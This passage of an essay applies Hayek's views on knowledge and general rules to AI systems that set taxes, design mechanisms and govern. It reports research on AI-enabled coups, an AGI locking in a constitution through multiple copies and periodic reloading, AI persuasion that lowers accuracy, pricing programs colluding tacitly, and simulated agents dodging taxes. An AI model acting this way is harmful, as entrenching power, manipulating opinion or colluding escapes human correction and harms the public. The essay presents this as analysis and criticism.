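- **Prices.** If two people are alike in everything the axioms mention, exchanging one for the other changes nothing. From this Komendarczyk and colleagues conclude that no statement in their formal language can say which allocation is socially best. Such a statement becomes possible once the language includes prices.
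- **Goals.** No algorithm can decide, for every economy the extended axioms allow, whether some feasible allocation reaches a given target. The planned proof builds an economy for every computer program and input. A method that judged all targets would presumably then reveal whether any program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do.

Komendarczyk and colleagues' claim covers any algorithm that runs on a physical device, including an AI much cleverer than people. They exempt an omniscient planner, such as a deity who sees every valuation and the whole future.

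Even so, a proof of the second result would matter little to someone writing rules. It would show that no single method works for every possible economy, but a government needs an answer for only one. Similarly, no method can detect every endless loop, yet programmers regularly prove that a particular program will finish. The axioms also assume that time never ends. If an economy has finitely many possible states and the target has a deadline ten years away, a computer could in principle check every course of events, however long that took. The limit would also apply equally to parliaments and to traders in a market, so it would not show that either does better than a machine.

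### Machines that choose taxes

Researchers have let machines choose rules and measured what happened. The best-known early project is the AI Economist, by Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and colleagues at the software company Salesforce, released in 2020 and published in revised form in 2022. In its simulated world, a few agents with different skills gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. A planning program sets the tax rate for each of seven income brackets in each of ten tax years, and returns the revenue to everyone in equal shares. The agents learn by trial and error how to earn the most for the least effort. Over many repetitions, the planner learns which taxes maximize a score that the researchers defined as total income multiplied by a measure of equality.

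The learned schedule scored 16 per cent higher than the best alternative, the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula for optimal taxes. When people replaced the agents in an online version of the game, the learned schedule did about as well as Saez's formula on the same measure.

The agents also learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. For example, if the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 of income and 10 per cent on anything above, someone who earns 100 in each of two years pays 80 in total, while someone who earns nothing and then 200 pays 50. The planner still did well because it had learned its schedule against agents that used such tricks.

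A tax schedule has the form Hayek required, since it is the same for everyone and leaves people to decide what to do. The experiment shows that a machine can improve such rules without telling anyone where to gather wood. But the planner could restart its economy many times, which no country can do. The researchers also chose the objective, and the agents had no way to refuse the tax.

"LLM Economist", by Seth Karten and colleagues (2025), replaced the simple agents with up to a hundred language models. Each played a worker with an income and a background based on American census data. Another language model proposed tax schedules and observed the results, and its schedules produced higher total welfare than Saez's formula. Welfare rose further when the simulated workers voted periodically. Language models probably imitate taxpayers better than the simple agents do, but the study does not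 show whether real workers would respond the same way.

### Rules chosen to win votes

In "Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI" (2022), Raphael Koster, Jan Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind used people's votes to decide what counted as a good rule. Four players received coins, often with one getting more than the others, and each chose how many to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60 per cent, and a rule determined how to share it out. If one player has 10 coins, the others have 4 each, and everybody contributes everything, the fund grows from 22 to 35.2. Equal sharing gives each player 8.8, so the richest loses by taking part. Sharing in proportion to contributions gives the richest 16 and the others 6.4 each, which leaves the initial inequality in place.

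The team first trained programs to play and vote as people had done, then trained an AI system to find the rule that would win the most votes from them. New groups of people played under the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted between them. The AI's rule won about two-thirds of the votes against equal sharing and about three-fifths against sharing by contribution. It paid people mainly according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, and gave rich players almost nothing back unless they contributed roughly half of theirs.

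This is better evidence than a simulation because real people chose the rule after living under it, if only for a few minutes. But three of the four players were usually poorer than the fourth, so a rule could win the vote by taking from that player. Applying the rule to everyone didn't prevent this, just as general rules didn't protect religious dissenters in Hayek's dispute with Hamowy. The votes also reflect what people wanted in a game with small stakes and rules they could see at a glance.

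Koster and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with a game in which players receive resources from a common pool and choose how much to give back. Their AI system learned to give generously when the pool was full and to temporarily give less to people who kept too much. It produced a larger and more equally shared surplus than the standard rules they compared it with. The researchers then studied its behavior and wrote a similar rule that people could understand, and players preferred this simpler version. Getting people to accept a rule may therefore require making it less complex.

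### Conventions nobody designed

Language models can also develop shared rules that nobody wrote. In "Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations" (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired models at random within groups of 24 to 200. Each model in a pair picked a name from a list, and both gained points if their choices matched. The models had a record of only their last few encounters and no information that they belonged to a larger group, but nearly all of them soon used the same name, as Hayek would have expected.

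Models that showed no preference when they chose alone still settled on some names much more often than others once they had interacted. A committed minority could overturn an established name, and the share it needed ranged from about 2 per cent to about two-thirds, depending on the model and the name. Damon Centola and colleagues had found in 2018 that about a quarter was enough in groups of people. Models with the same training are poor substitutes for a society of different minds, because a company that changes the training changes all of them at once.

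In "Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents" (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a game in which each unit a model gives away is worth two to the recipient. The richest half of each generation passed on its strategies to newcomers. Groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while groups of OpenAI's GPT-4o did not. The same selection process gave different results with different participants, which is a problem for anyone who trusts selection alone to produce cooperation.

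In another 2024 experiment, "Cooperate or Collapse", Giorgio Piatti and colleagues gave five language models a lake to fish together. Most groups emptied it, and even the best model kept the fish alive in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The models did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. This differs somewhat from Hayek's own test of whether we could want a rule for everyone, but the result shows that thinking about a general rule can help where unguided habits fail. Newer models may well do better.

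### Why anyone would obey

People may not follow a rule even if it is based on a good forecast and a good objective. Hayek held that all power rests on opinion, and he relied on this to keep legislatures to general rules. By opinion he meant a widespread tendency to approve of commands with certain attributes, even if people could not say what those attributes are. Opinion limits a ruler without any higher authority, since people need only withhold their support. Hayek thought this was true even of dictators, which is why they try so hard to control information.

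He took the idea from Hume, who wrote in *Essays, Moral, Political, and Literary* that governments rest on opinions about the public interest, the right to power and the right to property. Hayek added that a group can agree on written rules only if its members already hold similar opinions. A rule-writing system could not create that agreement by drafting well, but it might help people find it. In "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024), Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues had small groups discuss political questions through an AI system that drafted joint statements. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together.

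The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast modeled the dependence on opinion in "What Is Law?" (2012). They asked how law can work where nobody enforces it from above and people punish wrongdoers only by refusing to deal with them. Suppose a merchant sells tin to the can maker and the solder maker. He gains 30 by cheating one of them and loses 20 for each customer who then boycotts him, so he is deterred only if both do. Each buyer has their own idea of what counts as cheating, so to act together they need a public source that declares which acts are wrong.

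Each buyer also has to find joining boycotts worthwhile. Suppose it costs each of them 3 a year. One set of rules protects the can maker from losses of 8 and the solder maker from losses of 2, while another protects each from losses of 4.5. The first set has the higher total, 10 against 9. But under it the solder maker pays 3 for protection worth 2, so she stops joining boycotts, the merchant starts cheating, and both buyers lose their protection. A system that maximised the total without allowing for this would choose rules that nobody enforces.

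For Hadfield and Weingast, this need for coordination explains why law tends to be public, clear, stable and general. People have to know what the rule is and that others know it too. Medieval Iceland, which had courts but no police, had an official who recited a third of the law from memory at the assembly each summer. Their model does not require a human to write the rules, and an AI system that could explain any rule to anyone would make the law much clearer. But private explanations would not be enough on their own, because a boycott depends on everyone understanding the rule in the same way.

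The system could also influence the opinions that are supposed to limit it. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that AI could use nudges on such a scale that it would shape what a whole society thinks without anyone noticing. Nudges steer people by how they present a choice without removing any option, as when an employer enrols staff in a pension unless they opt out. He also reports doubts that ordinary nudges work at all once researchers correct for unpublished failures. The evidence that AI can persuade people through argument is stronger. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in 2025 and found that training a model to persuade could make it up to 51 per cent more persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

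If a system can produce the approval it needs, that approval is weak evidence that its rules are good. People's acceptance would count as a check only if they had other sources of information and some way to test the system's claims.

A ruler might also be able to replace approval with force. Hume observed that a sultan could drive his unarmed subjects like animals but had to win over his own guards. In "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove even this need, because a ruler whose police, soldiers and officials were machines would not depend on their agreement. Hayek's claim that power rests on opinion depends partly on how many people a ruler needs, and AI could greatly reduce that number.

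## One body of rules or many

A ruler whose police and soldiers are machines may not need his subjects' agreement, but other countries still limit his power, because his subjects can flee to them or notice that people there live better under different laws. One body of rules for the whole world would remove these checks, even if the rules were good at the start.

### A single authority at the top

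In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could stop would all qualify.

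A singleton could leave people to run their own lives. Bostrom imagines a machine that guarantees security and a few other background conditions, and that people hardly notice from day to day. Society under it could be as varied as a liberal democracy. Hayek's argument about knowledge has little force against such a singleton, because people could still use what they know.

Bostrom wants a good singleton mainly because it could solve problems of global coordination. It could end arms races, which are costly even when they do not lead to war, and stop a single state from using a decisive new technology against everyone else.

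Suppose ten equal countries can each reduce a pollutant that spreads around the world. A reduction costs the country that makes it 3 and brings benefits of 10, shared equally among all ten. A country that acts alone pays 3 and gets 1, so none acts, although each would be 7 better off if all did. The traders who had to choose between honesty and cheating faced a similar problem, but honest towns could at least outgrow dishonest ones. Here the group that would benefit is the whole world, so there are no other groups that it could outgrow or that could copy its rules. Hayek's theory of cultural evolution therefore gives little reason to expect good rules about global harms to emerge unaided.

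### What rivals make visible

Bostrom also gives the main argument against a singleton. When one state among many adopts a ruinous system, others may overtake it, its people may leave, and its neighbours' success may inspire reform. About 2.7 million people left East Germany for the West between 1949 and 1961, and many who stayed could watch West German television. The subjects of a bad singleton would have no other state to move to or compare with their own.

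Variety makes it less likely that everyone lives under bad rules at once, though it does not make the first choice of rules any better. Suppose the world consists of ten countries with equal populations, and any banking law they choose has a one in ten chance of causing a disaster. On average, a tenth of the world's people will live under a bad law whether each country chooses its own or one authority chooses for everybody. But the chance that everyone lives under a bad law is one in ten with a single choice and one in ten billion with ten independent ones. Countries that chose badly can then copy the others.

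The choices have to be independent, and often they are not. The American economist Robin Hanson observes in his Overcoming Bias post *Will World Government Rot?* that officials already hesitate to depart from the international consensus on medicine, finance, nuclear power and much else. Much of the variety could therefore disappear even without a world government.

Koralus argues that a society's ability to learn matters more in the long run than how good its present arrangements are. If people make most decisions with the help of one central AI system, they will seldom try the options it rules out, so they will seldom discover its mistakes. A rule-writing system could reduce this danger by deliberately allowing different rules in different places, as Bostrom suggests a good singleton might. But this would depend on its willingness to let others prove it wrong.

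Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Use of Knowledge in (AGI) Society*, use Hayek's argument about knowledge to argue against an AI singleton. To allocate resources well, the system would need "a camera on every corner" and a microphone on every person, and whoever captured it would inherit a complete surveillance system. Drago and Laine concede in a footnote that a government can take over the world without being able to run it well. Hayek's argument therefore implies that an all-planning singleton would perform badly, but not that it would fall, since poor performance endangers a government mainly when it has rivals.

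Hanson suspects that a world government would also decay. Large computer programs become so tangled that programmers eventually replace them, and legal systems become tangled too. In 2023 Marten Scheffer and three colleagues studied hundreds of premodern states and found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding, then levelled off. Unlike those states, a world government would have no other state to take over if it failed. Hanson leaves open whether a simple, modular world government could avoid decay.

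A competent world government might be more dangerous than a decaying one, because the better a single system is at achieving its goal, the more depends on what that goal is. In Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers futarchy, his proposal that voters choose measurable goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to achieve them. A world government run this way, with the goal of lasting as long as possible while keeping its residents happy, might block every rival while the population comfortably dwindled to nothing.

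Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post by an AI safety researcher, opposes putting even a well-meaning AI in charge. It credits the survival of the United States to checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents, and argues that an AI's good character likewise cannot replace a democratic process. The comparison is fair, although a defender of the AI could reply that its character need not change, while the country gets a new president every few years.

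### How a mistake could become permanent

That constancy is also dangerous. Rulers have always died, and their successors have changed course. The philosopher William MacAskill's essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this limit. MacAskill uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterwards. A locked-in society can still change, for instance if it is bound to go through booms and busts for ever.

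MacAskill describes how a dominant power could lock in a constitution with the help of AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or builds police and military machines that obey only the constitution.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no accident can destroy them all.
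4. From time to time it reloads the original to check whether the working copies have drifted from their purpose.

MacAskill compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Hayek wanted stable rules, but he also thought that legislatures sometimes need to correct even good judge-made law. Machines that followed the original text would prevent such corrections unless the text allowed people to amend it.

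Rulers would not need all this technology at the start. A world government that was secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty, and so on. If it had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each period, it would have a 48 per cent chance of surviving seven, or 1,270 years in total. Permanent power would require the chance of failure to shrink quickly from one period to the next, but a mistake that lasted a thousand years would be bad enough.

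In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of an earlier book by MacAskill, Hanson doubts that immortality would keep values fixed. Firms, cities and nations can in principle last forever, yet their values change, and software that never dies still goes wrong as the world changes. MacAskill's fourth step partly answers this, since no nation can consult an exact copy of its founders, but such a copy might still misjudge a world very different from the one it learned about.

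Ideas may already be narrowing somewhat without any government directing it. In "The Lock-in Hypothesis" (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues argue that language models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write. In records of conversations with OpenAI's models, they found that diversity dropped suddenly after the company released new versions, and stayed lower. The finding fits their hypothesis, but a change in who used the models, or for what, could have contributed.

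### When rivalry rewards bad rules

Competition between bodies of rules can also push the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen, which Guive Assadi calls an "evolutionary future" in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* One of his examples is the rise of agriculture, which he attributes to competitive pressure rather than choice. Three things could in principle prevent such a future: a world government, strong cooperation between states, or weapons and geography that make defence much easier than attack. Easy defence would let a society keep its own ways without fear of conquest, but MacAskill points out that it could also permanently fix whatever division of territory existed at the time.

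Strong cooperation has worked at least once. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and members could not trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed outside. The trade ban gave each country a reason to join regardless of its concern for the planet. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the parties have phased out about 99 per cent of the chemicals. Cutting carbon dioxide is much harder, because only a few firms made the ozone-destroying chemicals and they soon had substitutes.

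Rivalry between AI systems raises the same problem. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine competing AI systems that make phantom restaurant bookings to keep their users' options open. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking, and although each system has done its job, the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants. In simulated markets, pricing programs have also learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating with one another.

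Trivedi and colleagues consider the objection that a single well-aligned system would be safer than many. They reply that such a system would still have to deal with people, institutions and other programs that adapt to it, and that if its aims were subtly wrong, nothing else would catch the error. They think competition produces cooperation only where partners meet repeatedly, can identify one another and can punish cheats before the damage spreads, and that these conditions are often missing among AI systems.

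MacAskill concludes that the world may have to lock in a few institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in. He has suggested international limits on any one country's population, much as antitrust law stops one firm from dominating a market. Hanson replies that a power strong enough to restrain competition between nations could impose its own values on all of them. They disagree about whether anyone can build an authority strong enough to stop others from dominating but unable to dominate them itself.

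### Hayek's federation of 1939

Hayek proposed an authority of roughly this kind in September 1939, in *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism*. The essay, which FEE reprinted in 2017, supports a federation of democratic states whose main purpose is to keep the peace.

Hayek argued that a political union would not last without free movement of goods, people and money. Tariffs and separate currencies tie together the fortunes of everyone in a country, so that each economic dispute sets the same nations against one another. Without barriers, a fall in the price of wheat would set farmers against bakers throughout the federation, and the next dispute would divide people along different lines.

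Free movement would take many powers away from the member states. A state could not keep the price of coal high if cheaper coal came in from next door, and it could not run its own monetary policy. Hayek thought the federation could not take over some of these powers because its members would never agree on how to use them. He asked whether a French peasant would pay more for fertiliser to help the British chemical industry. Neither the states nor the federation would hold these powers, so there would be "less government all round".

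The federation would control defence, foreign policy and money. It could also stop states from interfering with trade, including by disguised means such as sanitary inspections, even where it had no power to act in their place. Hayek called this a negative power. He expected many other tasks to pass from the states to smaller districts. Because districts could not put up barriers, competition between them would limit what they did while leaving room for experiments.

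The European Union is the nearest thing to a test of Hayek's view. In 1979 its court ruled that West Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur, Cassis de Dijon, merely because it contained less alcohol than German law required. The court was exercising the negative power Hayek described, and both countries could go on making liqueur in their own way. But Hayek was wrong to think that member states could hardly ever agree to protect particular producers. From the 1960s they jointly kept farm prices high, at the expense of consumers in every country.

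Hayek's scheme is weakest where free trade gives an advantage to states whose lax laws cause harm. He noted that a single state in a federation finds it hard to restrict child labour, because goods from states without such laws will undersell its own. He offered no remedy. The United States adopted one in 1938, when Congress set limits on child labour for goods sold across state lines. The law was a general prohibition and did not plan anyone's output, so Hayek's theory gave him no strong reason to reject it. A federation probably needs some common minimum standards as well as open borders.

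### A fishery in Turkey

The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom (1933–2012) studied people who govern shared resources themselves. She belonged to a school of thought that her husband Vincent Ostrom and two colleagues began in 1961 with the idea of polycentric government, in which many decision-making centres are formally independent of one another. For example, a village, a region and a nation may each make rules about the same river.

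One of the cases in her *Governing the Commons* (1990) is the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about 100 fishers worked from boats with crews of two or three. In the early 1970s they fought over the best spots, sometimes violently. The local cooperative then spent more than a decade trying out rules, until it arrived at these:

- Every September the fishers list everyone with a licence and every usable fishing site. The sites are far enough apart that nets at one do not block the fish from reaching the next.
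- They draw lots for their first sites.
- From September to January each boat moves one site east every day. From January to May it moves one site west. The fish migrate along the coast, so this gives everyone a similar chance at them.

The fishers hardly needed inspectors, because anyone who took a good site on another fisher's day would find that fisher arriving at dawn to claim it. They settled the few breaches in the local coffeehouse. Ostrom thought that officials could not have designed these rules without spending a long time fishing there, which is Hayek's point about local knowledge applied to rule-making.

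The state still had a part, because Turkish law gave cooperatives authority over local arrangements, and the fishers left a copy of each year's agreement with the mayor and the police. The national government kept control of licences and provided legal backing, while the fishers decided who fished where and when. Alanya was a small place where people knew one another. Ostrom also described fisheries that failed, such as Bodrum, where many groups with different boats and interests could not agree on limits. She later argued that cities and regions could begin to cut carbon emissions without waiting for a global treaty, partly because they would benefit from cleaner air. That benefit would help, but in the example of the ten countries, each would still be better off doing nothing if its local benefit were less than 2.

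### Societies of AI agents

Several recent proposals would govern AI in a similarly layered way. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of specialised AI agents, none of which has it alone. To produce a financial report, one agent might find the company's filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, while a fourth assigns the work. Like Hayek, they cite scattered knowledge, but they also cite the expense of using one very capable model for every task.

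They propose four layers of protection: the design of the market in which the agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole, and outside regulation. The agents would reach outside data only through approved channels, and a person would check their payments, code and messages before these affected the real world. The common authority would control the boundaries and the safety standards. The agents would decide among themselves who does each task and at what price.

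*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) uses "permeability" to mean how much such a market and the human economy can affect each other. A completely sealed market would be useless, so the designers have to decide how much to let through. The paper also notes that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise, so the safeguards have to be in place beforehand. That speed makes it hard to have a person check everything that leaves the market. People could probably check only large or unusual transactions, and a general rule would have to cover the rest.

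In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines each person having an AI agent that bargains on their behalf. The idea builds on Ronald Coase's argument that neighbours could settle disputes over smoke or noise by private deals if bargaining cost nothing. The agent of a family with an asthmatic child might ask a fee for a diesel lorry to use their street, and the lorry's agent would pay or take another route, while an ambulance would pass free.

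Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, describes three nested layers. The state makes the law, enforces contracts and forbids catastrophic acts, such as releasing a pathogen, that nobody should be able to buy permission to commit. Companies that provide agents set their own terms, and customers can move to a competitor. Within those limits, each user sets their agent's goals.

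Bargaining is difficult when everyone has a veto. Suppose a developer would pay 500 to build in a street of 100 homes, and each owner would accept 3. If every owner holds out for 6, they ask for 600 in total, and a deal that would have benefited everyone collapses. Krier suggests that each owner privately enter the least they would accept, and that software turn the figures into one offer with the same payment for all. He thinks nobody would then gain by exaggerating, but that is true only if an owner's figure does not affect the price. If the highest figure sets the price, an owner who enters 4.9 instead of 3 raises everyone's payment to 4.9, and the developer still accepts because the total is 490.

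Faster agents cannot remove this problem, because it arises from information that people have reason to hide. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that if every member of a group can refuse and nobody outside adds money, the chance of agreeing on a worthwhile project generally falls towards zero as the group grows. Krier also proposes taxing owners on the value they claim and making those who block a project compensate the people their refusal harms. Both remedies restrict the right to refuse, so some public authority would have to impose them. He accepts that law and democratic politics must also settle who initially holds which rights, since a poor family may sell its right to clean air cheaply because it needs the money.

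These proposals assume that the many agents differ. Tomašev and colleagues say that their layers of protection work well together only if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. Yet they also expect that many agents may be copies of one model, which would help the agents coordinate. If that model's estimates of banking risk are wrong, ten thousand copies may all make the same bad loans. People would then have less to compare than if ten countries had written ten different banking laws.
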